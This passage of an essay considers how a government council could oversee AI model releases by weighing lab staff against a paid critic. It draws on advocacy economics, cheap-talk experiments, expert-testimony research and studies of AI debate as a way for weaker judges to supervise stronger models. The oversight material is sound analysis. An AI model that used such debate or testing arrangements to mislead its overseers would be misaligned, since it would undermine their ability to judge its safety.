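Now the council hires two people. One looks for benefits and gets a bonus only if access widens; the other looks for dangers and gets a bonus only if the council restricts access. Each wins when his own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2 is therefore enough, since it pays each of them 1 on average, just covering his costs. The council pays 2 in all for the same two searches, compared with 6 when it hired the neutral investigator.

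Whether the searches are worth paying for depends on how much the council loses from mistakes. Suppose it loses 10 if it leaves access alone when it should change it, or changes it when it should not, and 25 if it changes access in the opposite direction to the one needed. With no investigation it would leave access alone, be wrong half the time and lose 5 on average. With both searches its average loss falls to 1.8, so the information is worth 3.2. That is more than the two advocates cost and much less than the neutral investigator costs.

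The scheme also requires a council willing to act on one-sided evidence. If the benefits advocate has found something and the critic has not, there is still a one-in-six chance that the critic missed a danger. The council should widen access only if wrongly widening it would cause less than five times as much harm as missing the benefit. Ministers who feared wrongly widening access ten times as much as missing a benefit would never widen it on such evidence. The benefits advocate would realise that he could never win and would stop looking for evidence.

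### Hidden findings and searches in turn

If the neutral investigator can hide what he finds, the council can pay him less, but his advice is less useful. When he finds both a benefit and a danger, he shows the council only one, because showing one earns him a bonus and showing both does not. A second search can no longer make him lose the bonus from the first, so a bonus of 4.2 is enough to motivate him. But 16% of the time, the council sees only one of the two findings and changes access when it should have left it alone. Its average loss from wrong decisions rises from 1.8 to 3.4, and after paying him, it is worse off than if it had not investigated at all.

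When evidence takes effort to find, advocates have less to conceal. Beniers and colleagues point out that they look only for what they want to present. This holds as long as each search can turn up only one kind of evidence. But a test of how much a model helps chemists may also show that it helps poisoners. A benefits advocate would keep that result to himself, and the council would learn of the danger only if the critic found it independently.

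The two advocates cost only 2 because neither learns partway through what the other has found. Suppose instead that each search has two halves, and both sides learn after the first half what the other has found. Each half costs 0.5 and has a 55% chance of finding what is there, so together they still find it 80% of the time. If the critic has already found a danger, the benefits advocate can at best bring the council back to leaving access alone, which earns him nothing, so he stops. To keep him searching, the council has to reward him for an unchanged decision too, but then he can also earn money by doing nothing. Beniers and colleagues calculate that he must get twice as much for a win as for an unchanged decision. In the example, the council's total bill rises to 5.9.

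The council can avoid most of this extra cost by having the advocates search in turn and basing the second one's reward on what the first found. If the first found a benefit, the second, the critic, earns his reward by persuading the council to leave access alone after all. If the first found nothing, the critic earns it by persuading the council to restrict access. The total cost falls to 2.3, but the decision takes twice as long. If there is no extra time, each side can do only half its search, which costs even less but misses more.

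| Arrangement | Average loss from wrong decisions | Average pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| One neutral investigator who cannot hide findings | 1.8 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| One neutral investigator who can hide findings | 3.4 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Two advocates who report only at the end | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Two advocates who learn of each other's findings at half-time | 1.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
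| Two advocates in turn, over twice the time | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

When most European countries set their budgets, the spending ministries first make the case for their programmes, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Beniers and colleagues note another reason for this order when the choice is yes or no. A decision maker who favours the status quo can hear the case for a change before paying anyone to look for the case against it. At a joint lab that held models back by default, the staff would therefore make their case first and the critic would follow. Under cheap talk, a council worried about dangerous releases would want the critic to go first.

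### Paying for findings, and ordering them

An outside engineer can reproduce many AI test results, so a council might be able to pay investigators directly for their findings, which the employer in Dewatripont and Tirole's model could not do. That would remove much of the problem with hiring a neutral investigator, since finding evidence for one side would no longer cancel his pay for finding evidence for the other. Yet *Partisan Advocates*, which extends their model to pay that depends on the information provided, finds that people who already favour one side still cost less to hire than impartial ones. Someone who wants an AI model restricted, for example, will look for its dangers partly for his own satisfaction.

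Payment can also lead a single expert to look for evidence against his own first impression. In *Brave New Data* (2026), an expert starts with a private hunch about which of two states is true and can search for a certificate that proves one or the other. When searching takes little effort, the buyer does best to pay equally for either certificate. When it takes more, he should pay for only one, even if the two states are otherwise alike. Experts whose hunch points the other way then search for proof that they are wrong. On this logic, a council that paid only for proof of danger would get optimistic staff to search for dangers. However, some experts who strongly expect the rewarded result contribute nothing useful, because the buyer would make the same decision whether they found it or not.

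If the council orders the staff to disclose everything, the staff may have no reason to collect evidence. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) shows that this is true of an expert who must reveal all his evidence and cares only about what the listener believes. Suppose the council is 50% confident that a model is safe, and a test will move its confidence to either 80% or 20% with equal chances. The council's average confidence would still be 50%, so the staff will not pay for the test. If they could hide the 20% result, they would have a reason to run it, although the council would then be suspicious whenever it heard nothing. In equilibrium, giving experts more freedom to conceal evidence can lead them to disclose more of it.

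The council would therefore have to specify which tests to run as well as demand the results. But *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) finds that when the required tests do not depend on earlier results, the agent runs unrequested tests and reports selectively. The best policies make later requests, or the final decision, depend on earlier results, so the council would need someone who could interpret each round of results and decide what to request next.

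### Does a second expert make the first work less?

Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates gather evidence because the council pays them to. Many real experts already care about the outcome, and the council has no bonus to offer them. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) study such experts in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* and reach a much less favourable conclusion about competition. In their model, each expert chooses how much evidence to gather and then shows only what helps his side. Each gathers less when another expert is present, whether they have the same bias or opposing ones.

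Their reasoning starts from what an expert loses by not gathering evidence that would have helped him. Suppose the staff could prove to the council that it should be 90% confident that a model is safe, and that without this proof the council would be only 30% confident. The proof would raise the council's confidence by 60 points. Now add a critic who does his own tests. If the model is as safe as the staff's proof would show, the critic's tests will also tend to raise the council's confidence, perhaps to an average of 60% without the proof. The proof would then add only 30 points, although it takes as much work to obtain as before, so the staff have less reason to look for it. Kartik and colleagues conclude that a decision maker may do better with one well-informed expert than with several who know less, even when the others would oppose him.

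The two sets of results rest on different assumptions about what motivates the experts. The staff of a joint lab would have careers and beliefs tied to their models, and the council could hardly pay them a bonus for each vote, so the 2017 model probably describes them better. A critic hired by the council might be closer to Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates. Appointing one could therefore bring in new evidence but also reduce how much testing the staff do on their own initiative.

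The 2017 result depends heavily on the assumption that every extra point of the council's confidence is worth the same to the expert, which is doubtful when a council votes. If a release needs 70% confidence, moving ministers from 65% to 75% changes the outcome, while moving them from 20% to 30% does not. An opponent who threatened to push the council's confidence just below 70% could make the staff test more.

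The council might also do without advocates and investigate for itself. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) reports that the economist Hyun Song Shin found in 1998 that hearing two opposed parties is always better than the decision maker's own inquiry. The paper finds cases in which the inquiry is better, and notes that in Shin's model, the more the parties can be expected to know, the better the decision maker is at inquiry. Ministers at a joint lab would know far less than its staff, so their own inquiry would need expert investigators, and the council would again have to work out how to motivate them.

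### What a critic of an AI lab would need

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that rival experts do not always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. They are guaranteed to do so, whatever they want, if each expert acting alone can give the decision maker any fuller picture that all of them could produce together. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, find that competition also tends to increase information when experts see their results privately and may withhold them, provided each can run any test, including one whose results are closely correlated with those of another expert's test.

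A critic without access to the model does not meet this condition. Suppose only the staff can run the model with its safeguards off, and only the critic has records of how criminals use such tools. Either piece of evidence alone would be of little use for judging the risk. Each side may then leave its work undone, even if both would prefer the council to know the answer. A critic who could run the model himself would not have to wait for the staff.

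The critic's access to the model also affects how much the council learns when he finds nothing. In the example above, he finds an existing danger 80% of the time, so an empty search lowers the probability of a danger from 50% to 17%. If he has only two weeks and a limited version of the model, and so finds an existing danger 20% of the time, an empty search lowers the probability only to 44%. The council should then widen access to the model only if doing so wrongly would be less than 1.25 times as bad as missing the benefit, compared with five times before. Staff who want a model released therefore have reason to want a well-equipped critic. A poorly equipped critic also needs a larger reward to search at all, nearly 17 instead of 4.2, because he seldom wins.

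Computing power matters in the same way, since it largely determines what a test costs. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, model two adversaries who spend resources on public evidence to sway a decision maker. When evidence becomes more expensive for one of them, he collects less and his opponent collects more. In their laboratory test, subjects' choices came close to this prediction, with mistakes in about 15% of cases. If the staff could test on the lab's own cluster while the critic had to rent time elsewhere, the staff would supply most of the evidence. The critic also needs enough time, because if he starts only when the staff have finished, the council has to postpone its vote.

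The critic's pay should not come from the lab. If the lab can end his contract or offer him a job, reporting a danger may hurt his career, and he can avoid that by searching less or keeping quiet. A fixed salary from the council would solve that problem but would not give him a reason to search, and governments rarely pay large bonuses. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, attributes this to public bodies having many goals, some impossible to measure, and often no comparable body to measure them against. Officials work instead for promotion, re-election or a later job, and they build their careers around a mission. A mission that balances several goals may not serve an official's interests, and Tirole argues that governments can gain from giving different people a single cause each. On this view, a critic's office should only look for dangers, and its staff should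 be able to build careers on the dangers they find.

Such an office would have an incentive to exaggerate. Dewatripont and Tirole's model offers no protection against this, because they assume that nobody can forge evidence. A tester can often get a dangerous answer out of an AI model by giving it instructions and tools that no ordinary user would have. The transcript would be genuine, and an engineer could reproduce it, but the council would still have to judge whether the danger could arise outside the laboratory.

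## Does the theory hold when people play it out?

The models in the last two sections assume that advisers calculate exactly how far they can slant their advice, and that the listener correctly infers how much they have slanted it. Most people don't reason like that, so before relying on such an equilibrium, a council would want to know what ordinary people do in the same position.

The theory is hard to test in real legislatures. Battaglini and colleagues describe a long line of research on whether committees of the US Congress attract members with unusual preferences, who in theory should be bad sources of advice. The findings conflict, and they provide little evidence of how committee members use what they know, because outsiders rarely learn what that was. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses what fact to show the advisers and records everything that follows.

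### One adviser or two on a single scale

Battaglini and colleagues tested the models of advice on a single scale in a game played by 320 undergraduates in Hong Kong. In each round a computer drew a number from 0 to 100 and showed it only to the advisers. Each adviser reported a number to the listener, who then chose an action between 0 and 100. The listener earned most if the action matched the number drawn. One adviser earned most if the action was 10 points above that number (20 in other sessions). When there was a second adviser, he earned most if the action was the same distance below it. Everyone knew the biases. The students played 30 rounds with changing partners, learned the true number after each round, and earned about US$16 on average.

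The table gives the listeners' average squared error. The scale runs to 100 instead of 1, which makes squared errors 10,000 times as large as in the release example. A listener who ignored all advice and chose 50 would have an average squared error of 833. The predictions for two advisers come from the equilibria that Gilligan and Krehbiel described in 1989.

| Arrangement | Bias 10, predicted | Bias 10, observed | Bias 20, predicted | Bias 20, observed |
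|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 308 | 134 | 608 | 383 |
| Two advisers, listener chooses freely | 53 | 94 | 427 | 307 |
| Two advisers, listener accepts one adviser's proposal or keeps 50 | 73 | 131 | 187 | 368 |

With a free choice, the error was 30% lower with a second adviser at a bias of 10, and 20% lower at a bias of 20. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the test compares only four groups of students with four others, so it could easily miss a modest gain. When every two-adviser group is compared with every one-adviser group, the two-adviser group did better in 12 of the 16 pairings at a bias of 10, and in 13 of 16 at a bias of 20. The results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from a second adviser or with none, but the differences are much smaller than the predicted fall from 308 to 53.

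If the adviser made the decision and always chose his own favourite action, the error would be 93 at a bias of 10 and 347 at a bias of 20. Listeners with one adviser had larger errors at both levels. Listeners with two advisers only matched the adviser's error at the lower bias and had a slightly smaller error at the higher one.

The last row of the table tests the closed rule, which does much better than the open rule in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium when the advisers are very biased. In the experiment, the closed rule produced larger errors than the open rule at both biases, although the difference was only marginally significant at 10 and not significant at 20. At a bias of 10, the proposing adviser asked for exactly what he wanted 70% of the time. Decisions averaged about 6.5 points too high at both biases. At a bias of 20, listeners also kept the status quo in 44% of rounds, more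 often than in equilibrium. The experiment therefore doesn't support the theoretical case for accepting slanted proposals from very biased staff.

### Why the second adviser added so little

Lone advisers revealed more than the theory predicts, a pattern that economists call overcommunication and that recurs in experiments with a single adviser. In theory, an adviser with a bias of 10 can credibly say only whether the number is below or above 30. The students' advice was much more precise, and listeners' choices rose with the true number along the whole scale. Advice was somewhat vague near the top, where at a bias of 20 the choices bunched around 80 for most numbers above 60. A prominent explanation for overcommunication is that people dislike lying. With one adviser at a bias of 10, the error was less than half the predicted error, so a second adviser had much less to correct.

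When there were two advisers, they exaggerated in opposite directions, and the true number lay between their reports in more than 95% of rounds. If each had asked for what he wanted, the reports would have been at most 20 points apart at the lower bias and 40 at the higher, but the gaps averaged 48 and 75. At a bias of 20, the adviser who wanted less sometimes reported 0 when the true number was nearly 70, and the one who wanted more sometimes reported 100 when it was just above 20.

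A listener who hears 0 from one adviser and 100 from the other learns very little, and many listeners responded by choosing 50. Battaglini and colleagues call this tendency to ignore two conflicting messages the confusion effect. At a bias of 20, listeners with two advisers chose an action within half a point of 50 in 10.7% of rounds, although the true number was that close to 50 in only 0.5% of them. Listeners with one adviser did this significantly less often. At a bias of 10, the effect was weaker and the difference between one adviser and two was not significant.

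"Confusion" may be a slightly unfair word, because 50 is a sensible answer if advisers say 0 and 100 for almost any number in the middle of the scale. When at least one report was not at an end of the scale, the average of the two was a good guide to the best action, and listeners' choices tended to rise with that average. Part of the problem is therefore that the advisers' reports reached the limits of the scale. Training ministers to weigh conflicting advice would not help if the advice no longer contained information.

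Nobody in the experiment behaved as the fully revealing equilibria require. Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium for two advisers who report at the same time predicts zero error at both levels of bias, but the error more than tripled when the bias doubled. Even at the lower bias, the more truthful adviser came within half a point of the true number in only 6% of his reports.

The closed rule worked better when Battaglini and colleagues let the adviser who could only comment name a range, such as 30 to 45, instead of a single number. At a bias of 10, the error fell to 75, significantly below the 134 with one adviser. At a bias of 20, it was 351, not significantly better than with one adviser. A range may be easier than a rival number to reconcile with a proposal, and a council could easily ask its critic for a range.

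In theory, when experts speak in turn, a second expert should help a great deal if his bias opposes the first's and add nothing if their biases are similar. Minozzi and Woon (2019) tested this in *The limited value of a second opinion*, varying the size of the advisers' biases and whether they were alike or opposed. Listeners did no better with a second opinion in either case. They extracted the same amount of information in every condition, and more than the theory predicts.

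Minozzi and Woon argue that advisers exaggerate in their own favour without much strategy, and that listeners recognise this and subtract it. That would explain why a second opinion helped so little. If a listener can already correct one adviser's fairly regular exaggeration, a second adviser who knows the same fact has little to add.

The correction may get harder over time. In an earlier experiment, Minozzi and Woon (2016, *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*) kept each adviser's bias secret from the other players. The advisers exaggerated more over the rounds, and communication broke down. A later literature review nevertheless describes the outcome as close to full revelation. Both descriptions could be partly right, because opposite exaggerations roughly cancel when a listener averages them, until one adviser reaches the end of the scale and the other does not.

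### When exaggeration is expensive

Staff at a joint lab who exaggerated their figures would risk an audit. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024), the source of the review just mentioned, tested what happens when lying costs money. Its online experiment involved 192 students from the University of Trento.

The computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and the listener had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser gained 800 points if the listener guessed positive, and the other gained 800 if she guessed negative. An adviser who reported a false number lost 8⅓ points for every unit by which it differed from the true one.

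With those costs, a listener could in principle always guess correctly after hearing only one adviser. She would believe the adviser who wanted "positive" only if he reported 96 or more. If the true number were −5, he would lose 842 points by claiming 96, more than he could gain. If it were 5, he would lose only 758, so he would make the claim. She could therefore infer the sign from whether he exaggerated that much.

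The students didn't play as the theory predicts. Listeners guessed wrong 27.8% of the time with one adviser and 26.0% of the time with two. Guessing blind would have been wrong 50% of the time. The advisers told the exact truth in about half their reports. Competing advisers together spent about twice as much on lying as a lone adviser did, and their lies mostly cancelled out, so the three players' combined earnings were significantly lower with competition. A contest between a lab's staff and a critic could similarly take up a lot of expert time without improving the council's decisions.

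When both reports had the same sign, listeners followed them at least 98% of the time. When the signs differed, they guessed positive and negative about equally often. Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that they were disregarding the reports, which would be the confusion effect again in a different game. But the even split is weak evidence for this. Positive and negative numbers were equally likely, so listeners who carefully compared the two reports would also have guessed each way about half the time.

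### When advisers choose the test but cannot change the result

The evidence that competition helps is stronger when advisers cannot lie. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) studied advisers who choose how to investigate a question but must let the listener see the result. An AI lab's staff are in a similar position if they decide which tests to run but cannot alter the logs.

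The listener had to guess the colour of a ball drawn from a box of three red and seven blue. An adviser who wanted her to guess red could choose a perfect detector, a biased one or none. The biased detector reported every red ball as red, but also 20% of blue balls. A listener who sees "red" from this detector should still guess red, because the ball is red 68% of the time. The biased detector therefore gets her to guess red 44% of the time, compared with 30% for the perfect one. She is right 86% of the time, up from 70% if she always guessed blue without a detector.

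In the competitive version, a second adviser, who wanted the listener to guess blue, saw the first adviser's result and then chose a detector. His biased detector always recognised a blue ball but reported 20% of red balls as blue. If both advisers use biased detectors and the listener interprets the results correctly, she is right 94% of the time, because each detector helps correct the other's mistakes. In equilibrium, the first adviser expects this and chooses the perfect detector, so the listener is always right.

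Wu and Ye found that a second adviser significantly increased the information listeners received, and listeners earned more. But the first adviser still chose the biased detector more often than any other. That detector paid him as well as the perfect one, because second advisers didn't always choose the best reply and listeners didn't always believe them when they did. Most of the extra information came directly from the second adviser's detector, and the threat of competition did little to make the first adviser more open.

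Albertazzi and colleagues' review reports a similar pattern in experiments on withholding. Contrary to the theory, a single adviser who can hide a fact but not misstate it does not disclose everything. Sheth's 2021 experiment found that competition significantly increased disclosure and left listeners better off, though some information stayed hidden. Together, these studies suggest that a critic is more useful to a council if he can run tests and publish results than if he can only give his opinion.

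### Two questions at once

Battaglini's solution for decisions with several dimensions was to rely on each expert only where his interests match the council's. Two groups of experimenters tested it. Lai, Lim and Wang (2014), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, ran their experiment with 492 students in Taiwan. The listener had to identify a fact with two parts, left or right and up or down, whose four combinations were equally likely.

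In theory, two advisers should have revealed everything in either version of the game, and one should have given the listener a 50% chance of finding the right combination. In the easier version, one adviser always shared the listener's preference between left and right, and the other always shared the listener's preference between up and down. Listeners found the right combination 73% of the time with both advisers and 45% with one. Even when the two recommendations contradicted each other completely, listeners mostly took left or right from one adviser and up or down from the other. In the harder version, each adviser faced one combination in which he disagreed with the listener on both parts. Listeners then succeeded 48% of the time with two advisers and 39% with one, both better than the 25% expected from guessing.

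The largest improvement came from limiting what the advisers could say. Until then, each had made a recommendation on both parts of the decision. When Lai and colleagues let one adviser speak only about left or right and the other only about up or down, listeners in the harder version succeeded 84% of the time instead of 48%. The advisers could no longer contradict each other, and each now usually told the truth even when his favourite action differed from the listener's on both parts.

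That success depended on every pair of messages describing a possible combination. Lai and colleagues also ran a version with only three possible combinations, so the advisers' messages could together point to one that didn't exist. Listeners then responded in ways that rewarded dishonest advice, and the benefit of restricting the advisers disappeared. Ambrus and Takahashi had found the same weakness in theory, where two reports can add up to more than the whole budget.

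Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, gave 249 students in New York a much harder task. Listeners had to identify a point on each of two dials marked in degrees, with 129,600 possible combinations. Scores ran from 0%, for choices no better than random, to 100% for an exact match. When each adviser agreed with the listener about one dial and wanted a reading 60 degrees higher on the other, listeners scored 77%, and nearly a quarter of their choices were exactly right.

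Vespa and Wilson then gave both advisers a bias on both dials. On one dial, the advisers wanted settings 45 degrees off the truth in opposite directions, and on the other, both wanted 45 degrees too much. The listener can still work out the truth, but only by using what the advisers say about one dial to interpret what they say about the other.

Suppose the right reading is 100 on both dials. One adviser reports 60 and 140, and the other reports 160 and 160. They exaggerate in opposite directions on the first dial, so the gap of 100 between their reports is the sum of their exaggerations. They exaggerate in the same direction on the second dial, so the gap of 20 is the difference. Only exaggerations of 40 and 60 fit both gaps, and removing them gives 100 on each dial. The students usually didn't combine the two dials this way. They chose something near the midpoint of the two reports on the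 first dial and about 30 degrees below the midpoint on the second, which in this example gives roughly 110 and 120.

They scored 39% on average in this version and 56% in an intermediate one. The advisers' reports were also noisier in the harder versions, but Vespa and Wilson attribute at most half of the loss to that. The rest came from listeners who treated the two dials as separate problems. The experiment had no group with a single adviser, so it can't show whether two are better than one.

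A joint lab's staff and its critic might well be biased in this way. They could disagree about how widely to release a model while both wanting a bigger testing budget than the council thinks right. The size of their disagreement about the release would help the council judge how far both were inflating the budget, but these results suggest that few people would think to use it. Vespa and Wilson propose that whoever sets the terms of a debate should frame the questions so that each adviser is unbiased on one of them. Lai and colleagues' results suggest going further and asking each adviser only about that question.

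### How far students resemble a council

The students in these experiments played with strangers for small sums, using numbers that meant nothing to them. Some of the differences between these games and real advising would probably make a second adviser more useful to a council. Lone student advisers may have told the truth as often as they did because they had little to gain by lying. An engineer whose project the council might cancel has more to lose by being candid. If lone experts are less honest when more is at stake, a second adviser who opposes them has more to correct.

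The council would also deal with the same people for years, whereas Albertazzi and colleagues reshuffled their groups every round to keep reputations from forming. Battaglini and colleagues repeated their experiment with partners who stayed together for the whole session. Some differences gained or lost statistical significance, including part of the comparison between one adviser and two, but none reversed. But thirty rounds in an afternoon are a weak substitute for years of working together, and no participant could later hire or sack another.

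The students learned the true number after every round, so they could see how far each kind of adviser tended to exaggerate. A council of ministers would vote on only a few models a year, and if it held a model back, it might never learn how dangerous that model was. It would therefore have much less chance to learn how far to discount what its staff or its critic claimed.

Reputation can also distort advice. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani studied advisers whose reward depended on seeming well informed. Evaluators judged them by comparing each report with what happened. The advisers were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, and when evaluators expected them to be truthful. If most people at a lab already believed that a model was safe, a tester who wanted to look competent might play down a worrying result.

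Perhaps the most important difference is that in most of these experiments the students could not give reasons. An adviser could send only a number or a choice, and the listener couldn't ask how he had reached it. An opposing brief would contain arguments and test results, and ministers could question its author and ask the staff to reply. That should make it harder for two exaggerations to cancel out, if ministers can tell a good argument from a bad one. Other researchers have tested that ability with jurors and with AI systems that debate each other.

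## Can officials who are not experts tell which expert is right?

If the staff of a joint lab told the council that a model was safe and a critic told it that the model was dangerous, most ministers could not check either claim. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem and asks whether novices, while they remain novices, can ever have good reason to believe one expert over another. Socrates raises a similar worry in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

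The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly. Goldman replies that a minister who lacks the expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking they are good. He names five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the number of other experts on each side, other people's assessments of their competence (including their qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records. A novice can assess either the issue itself or the people who testify about it, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out. Goldman and his successors mostly assess the people, because experts' training gives them a large advantage over novices in judging the issue.

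### Judging the arguments

Goldman thinks a minister can rarely tell which expert is right by judging their arguments on the merits. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth outsiders cannot check. A minister can understand the claim that an AI model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a poison, and she could send an official to watch the test. But she cannot check the claim that nobody will be able to undo those refusals by retraining the model, or judge how strongly 98 refusals support the conclusion that the model is safe. If the opposing expert disputes both points, she cannot tell from the arguments whom to believe.

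An official who is not an expert can still compare how the two experts argue. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages to reply. The listener cannot tell whether the answers are right, but the best explanation may be that the first expert knows more. Goldman treats this as evidence, but not conclusive evidence. He puts less weight on speed and fluency, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing more.

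At a joint lab, this sign would often favour the staff. They would have worked with the model for months, and a critic who could not run it would have no data to answer them with. The staff would look better informed because on most points they would be, but they might not have looked for the particular danger that worried the critic.

Boudreau and McCubbins's *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009) examined what listeners can learn from two opposed experts when the right answer is known. Students had 60 seconds to choose between two possible answers to each maths problem, taken from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. In most versions, two other students saw the right answer and advised the rest. One adviser gained 50 cents for every student who answered correctly, and the other gained 50 cents for every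 student who answered wrongly. The listeners knew that the advisers had opposing interests but not which adviser gained from right answers.

In the simplest version, each adviser only named an answer. In another, the advisers gave reasons and could reply to each other over three turns each. The listeners then read an anonymous transcript, so nobody's voice or manner could sway them. Other versions fined advisers for false statements, or had the experimenter replace every false statement with the right answer.

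The table gives the students' estimated earnings per problem. The stronger students had SAT maths scores of 680 or more. The weaker ones scored between 450 and 660, so some of them were better at maths than most Americans who take the test. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the students who worked without advice got it right.

| Version | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
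|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisers | 9 cents | 16 cents | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Two opposed advisers name an answer | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Advisers also exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Advisers pay $1 for a false statement | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Advisers pay $15 for a false statement | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Experimenter corrects every false statement | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

The figures come from a regression, which is why one of them exceeds the 50 cents a student could actually earn.

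Weaker students did no better when they heard only the advisers' opposed answers. When they also read the advisers' reasons, they earned 27 cents, three times what they earned without advice. Stronger students still earned 7 cents more, but the difference was not statistically significant, which is encouraging for a council of non-experts. The gain came from the easy problems, though. On the hard ones, students who read the reasons earned 12 cents, no more than students who heard only the answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most students could not follow the reasons on hard problems, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying.

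In an earlier analysis of the same experiments, with 324 participants, Boudreau and McCubbins looked at how often the advisers told the truth. When the advisers exchanged reasons, the friendly one always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so listeners only had to work out which was which. On hard problems, the reasons did little to help them do that. Fines worked better because they changed what the advisers said. A hostile adviser who fooled eleven listeners gained $5.50, yet a $1 fine made advisers about as truthful as a $15 fine.

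Some individual figures are erratic. Students lost an average of 9 cents on hard problems when the experimenter corrected false statements only half the time, but earned 43 cents when the same arrangement included a $1 fine for getting caught. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure, and it is awkward for a council because ministers need help with the hard questions.

### AI systems that argue before a weaker judge

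AI researchers have a closely related problem, because people may one day need to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one. In their first experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% when two opponents took turns choosing them.

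Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether debates between AI models help human judges find the right answer. The judges answered questions about a story they could not read. Two AI debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the text. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help.

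That comparison favors debate more than a comparison with a joint lab would, because the experiment was designed so that the lone adviser was wrong in half the cases, and a lab's staff would presumably be right much more often. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) also let the AI advisers choose which answer to defend. The judges, which were weaker AI models, still accepted a wrong answer less often after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

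Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters but reasoned less well, as with questions in mathematics or logic. The human students had much the same difficulty with their SAT problems. In both cases, debate was most useful for bringing out facts that the judge could recognise once somebody presented them.

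This distinction affects how a council might use a critic. If he claims that the staff's report omits a test in which the model helped someone plan an attack, he can show ministers the record of that test. But if he claims that the staff used the wrong statistical method to estimate how often such attacks will succeed, ministers will have to follow technical arguments from both sides.

AI systems have become much better at arguing since 2024, but ministers' ability to judge arguments has not improved. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by having each one draft several arguments and use the one that a model rated most convincing. The judges became more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill need not be dangerous when both sides have it. But each question had one correct answer, and the source text contained the proof. Whether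 a model is safe enough to release is partly a forecast and partly a question of how much risk to accept, so the side with the better case may have no such proof to quote.

### Jurors who stop believing both experts

Courts have relied on opposing experts for much longer. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. The justices added that if some got through, cross-examination and contrary evidence would limit its effect on jurors. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews the research she and others have done since then on whether those safeguards work.

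One of the experiments used a written transcript of a criminal trial. The defence called an expert, and the researchers varied the quality of the research behind his testimony. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who did not discuss the methods of that research, or one who attacked them. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert, whether the research was good or bad and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. If opposing experts worked as the Court expected, jurors should have discounted the defence expert mainly when his research was poor. Instead, they became sceptical of all the expert testimony and no better at spotting the flaws.

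*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) found the same general scepticism in three more studies, which used a sexual harassment case, research on how suggestible children are, and a murder trial. Levett also tried several ways of improving the opposing expert's testimony, but concluded only that they might have potential.

Kovera reports that jurors made better use of the opposing expert's critique when the expert used a visual demonstration to explain the flaws and show how they undermined the conclusions. Cross-examination by a lawyer who understood the science helped jurors notice that a study had no control group, but not that a study failed to measure what it claimed to or that a psychological test gave unreliable scores.

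Ministers and their officials have more education than the average juror, but research on judges and lawyers suggests this may not help much. Kovera and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit an expert's study of workplace harassment, and varied the quality of its design. The quality made no difference to the judges' decisions. When attorneys saw the same material, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude it. Their answers did not depend on the study's quality either, and they questioned the design of the good study as often as the designs of the flawed ones.

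Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, likewise warn that judges as well as jurors may have trouble resolving conflicts between experts. In a separate law review article, Hans lists research methods, statistics and estimates of probability among the kinds of evidence jurors find hardest, and a lab's safety assessment would consist almost entirely of these.

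Other experiments look more encouraging at first. The public typically believes that fingerprint experts never make mistakes, according to *Battling to a Draw* (2025) from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) tested whether a defence expert could weaken that belief in a mock trial with 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. Depending on the version of the trial, the expert explained the general risk of error in comparing prints, said he had examined the crime-scene print and judged it unsuitable for comparison, or said he had compared the prints himself and concluded that the defendant was not the source.

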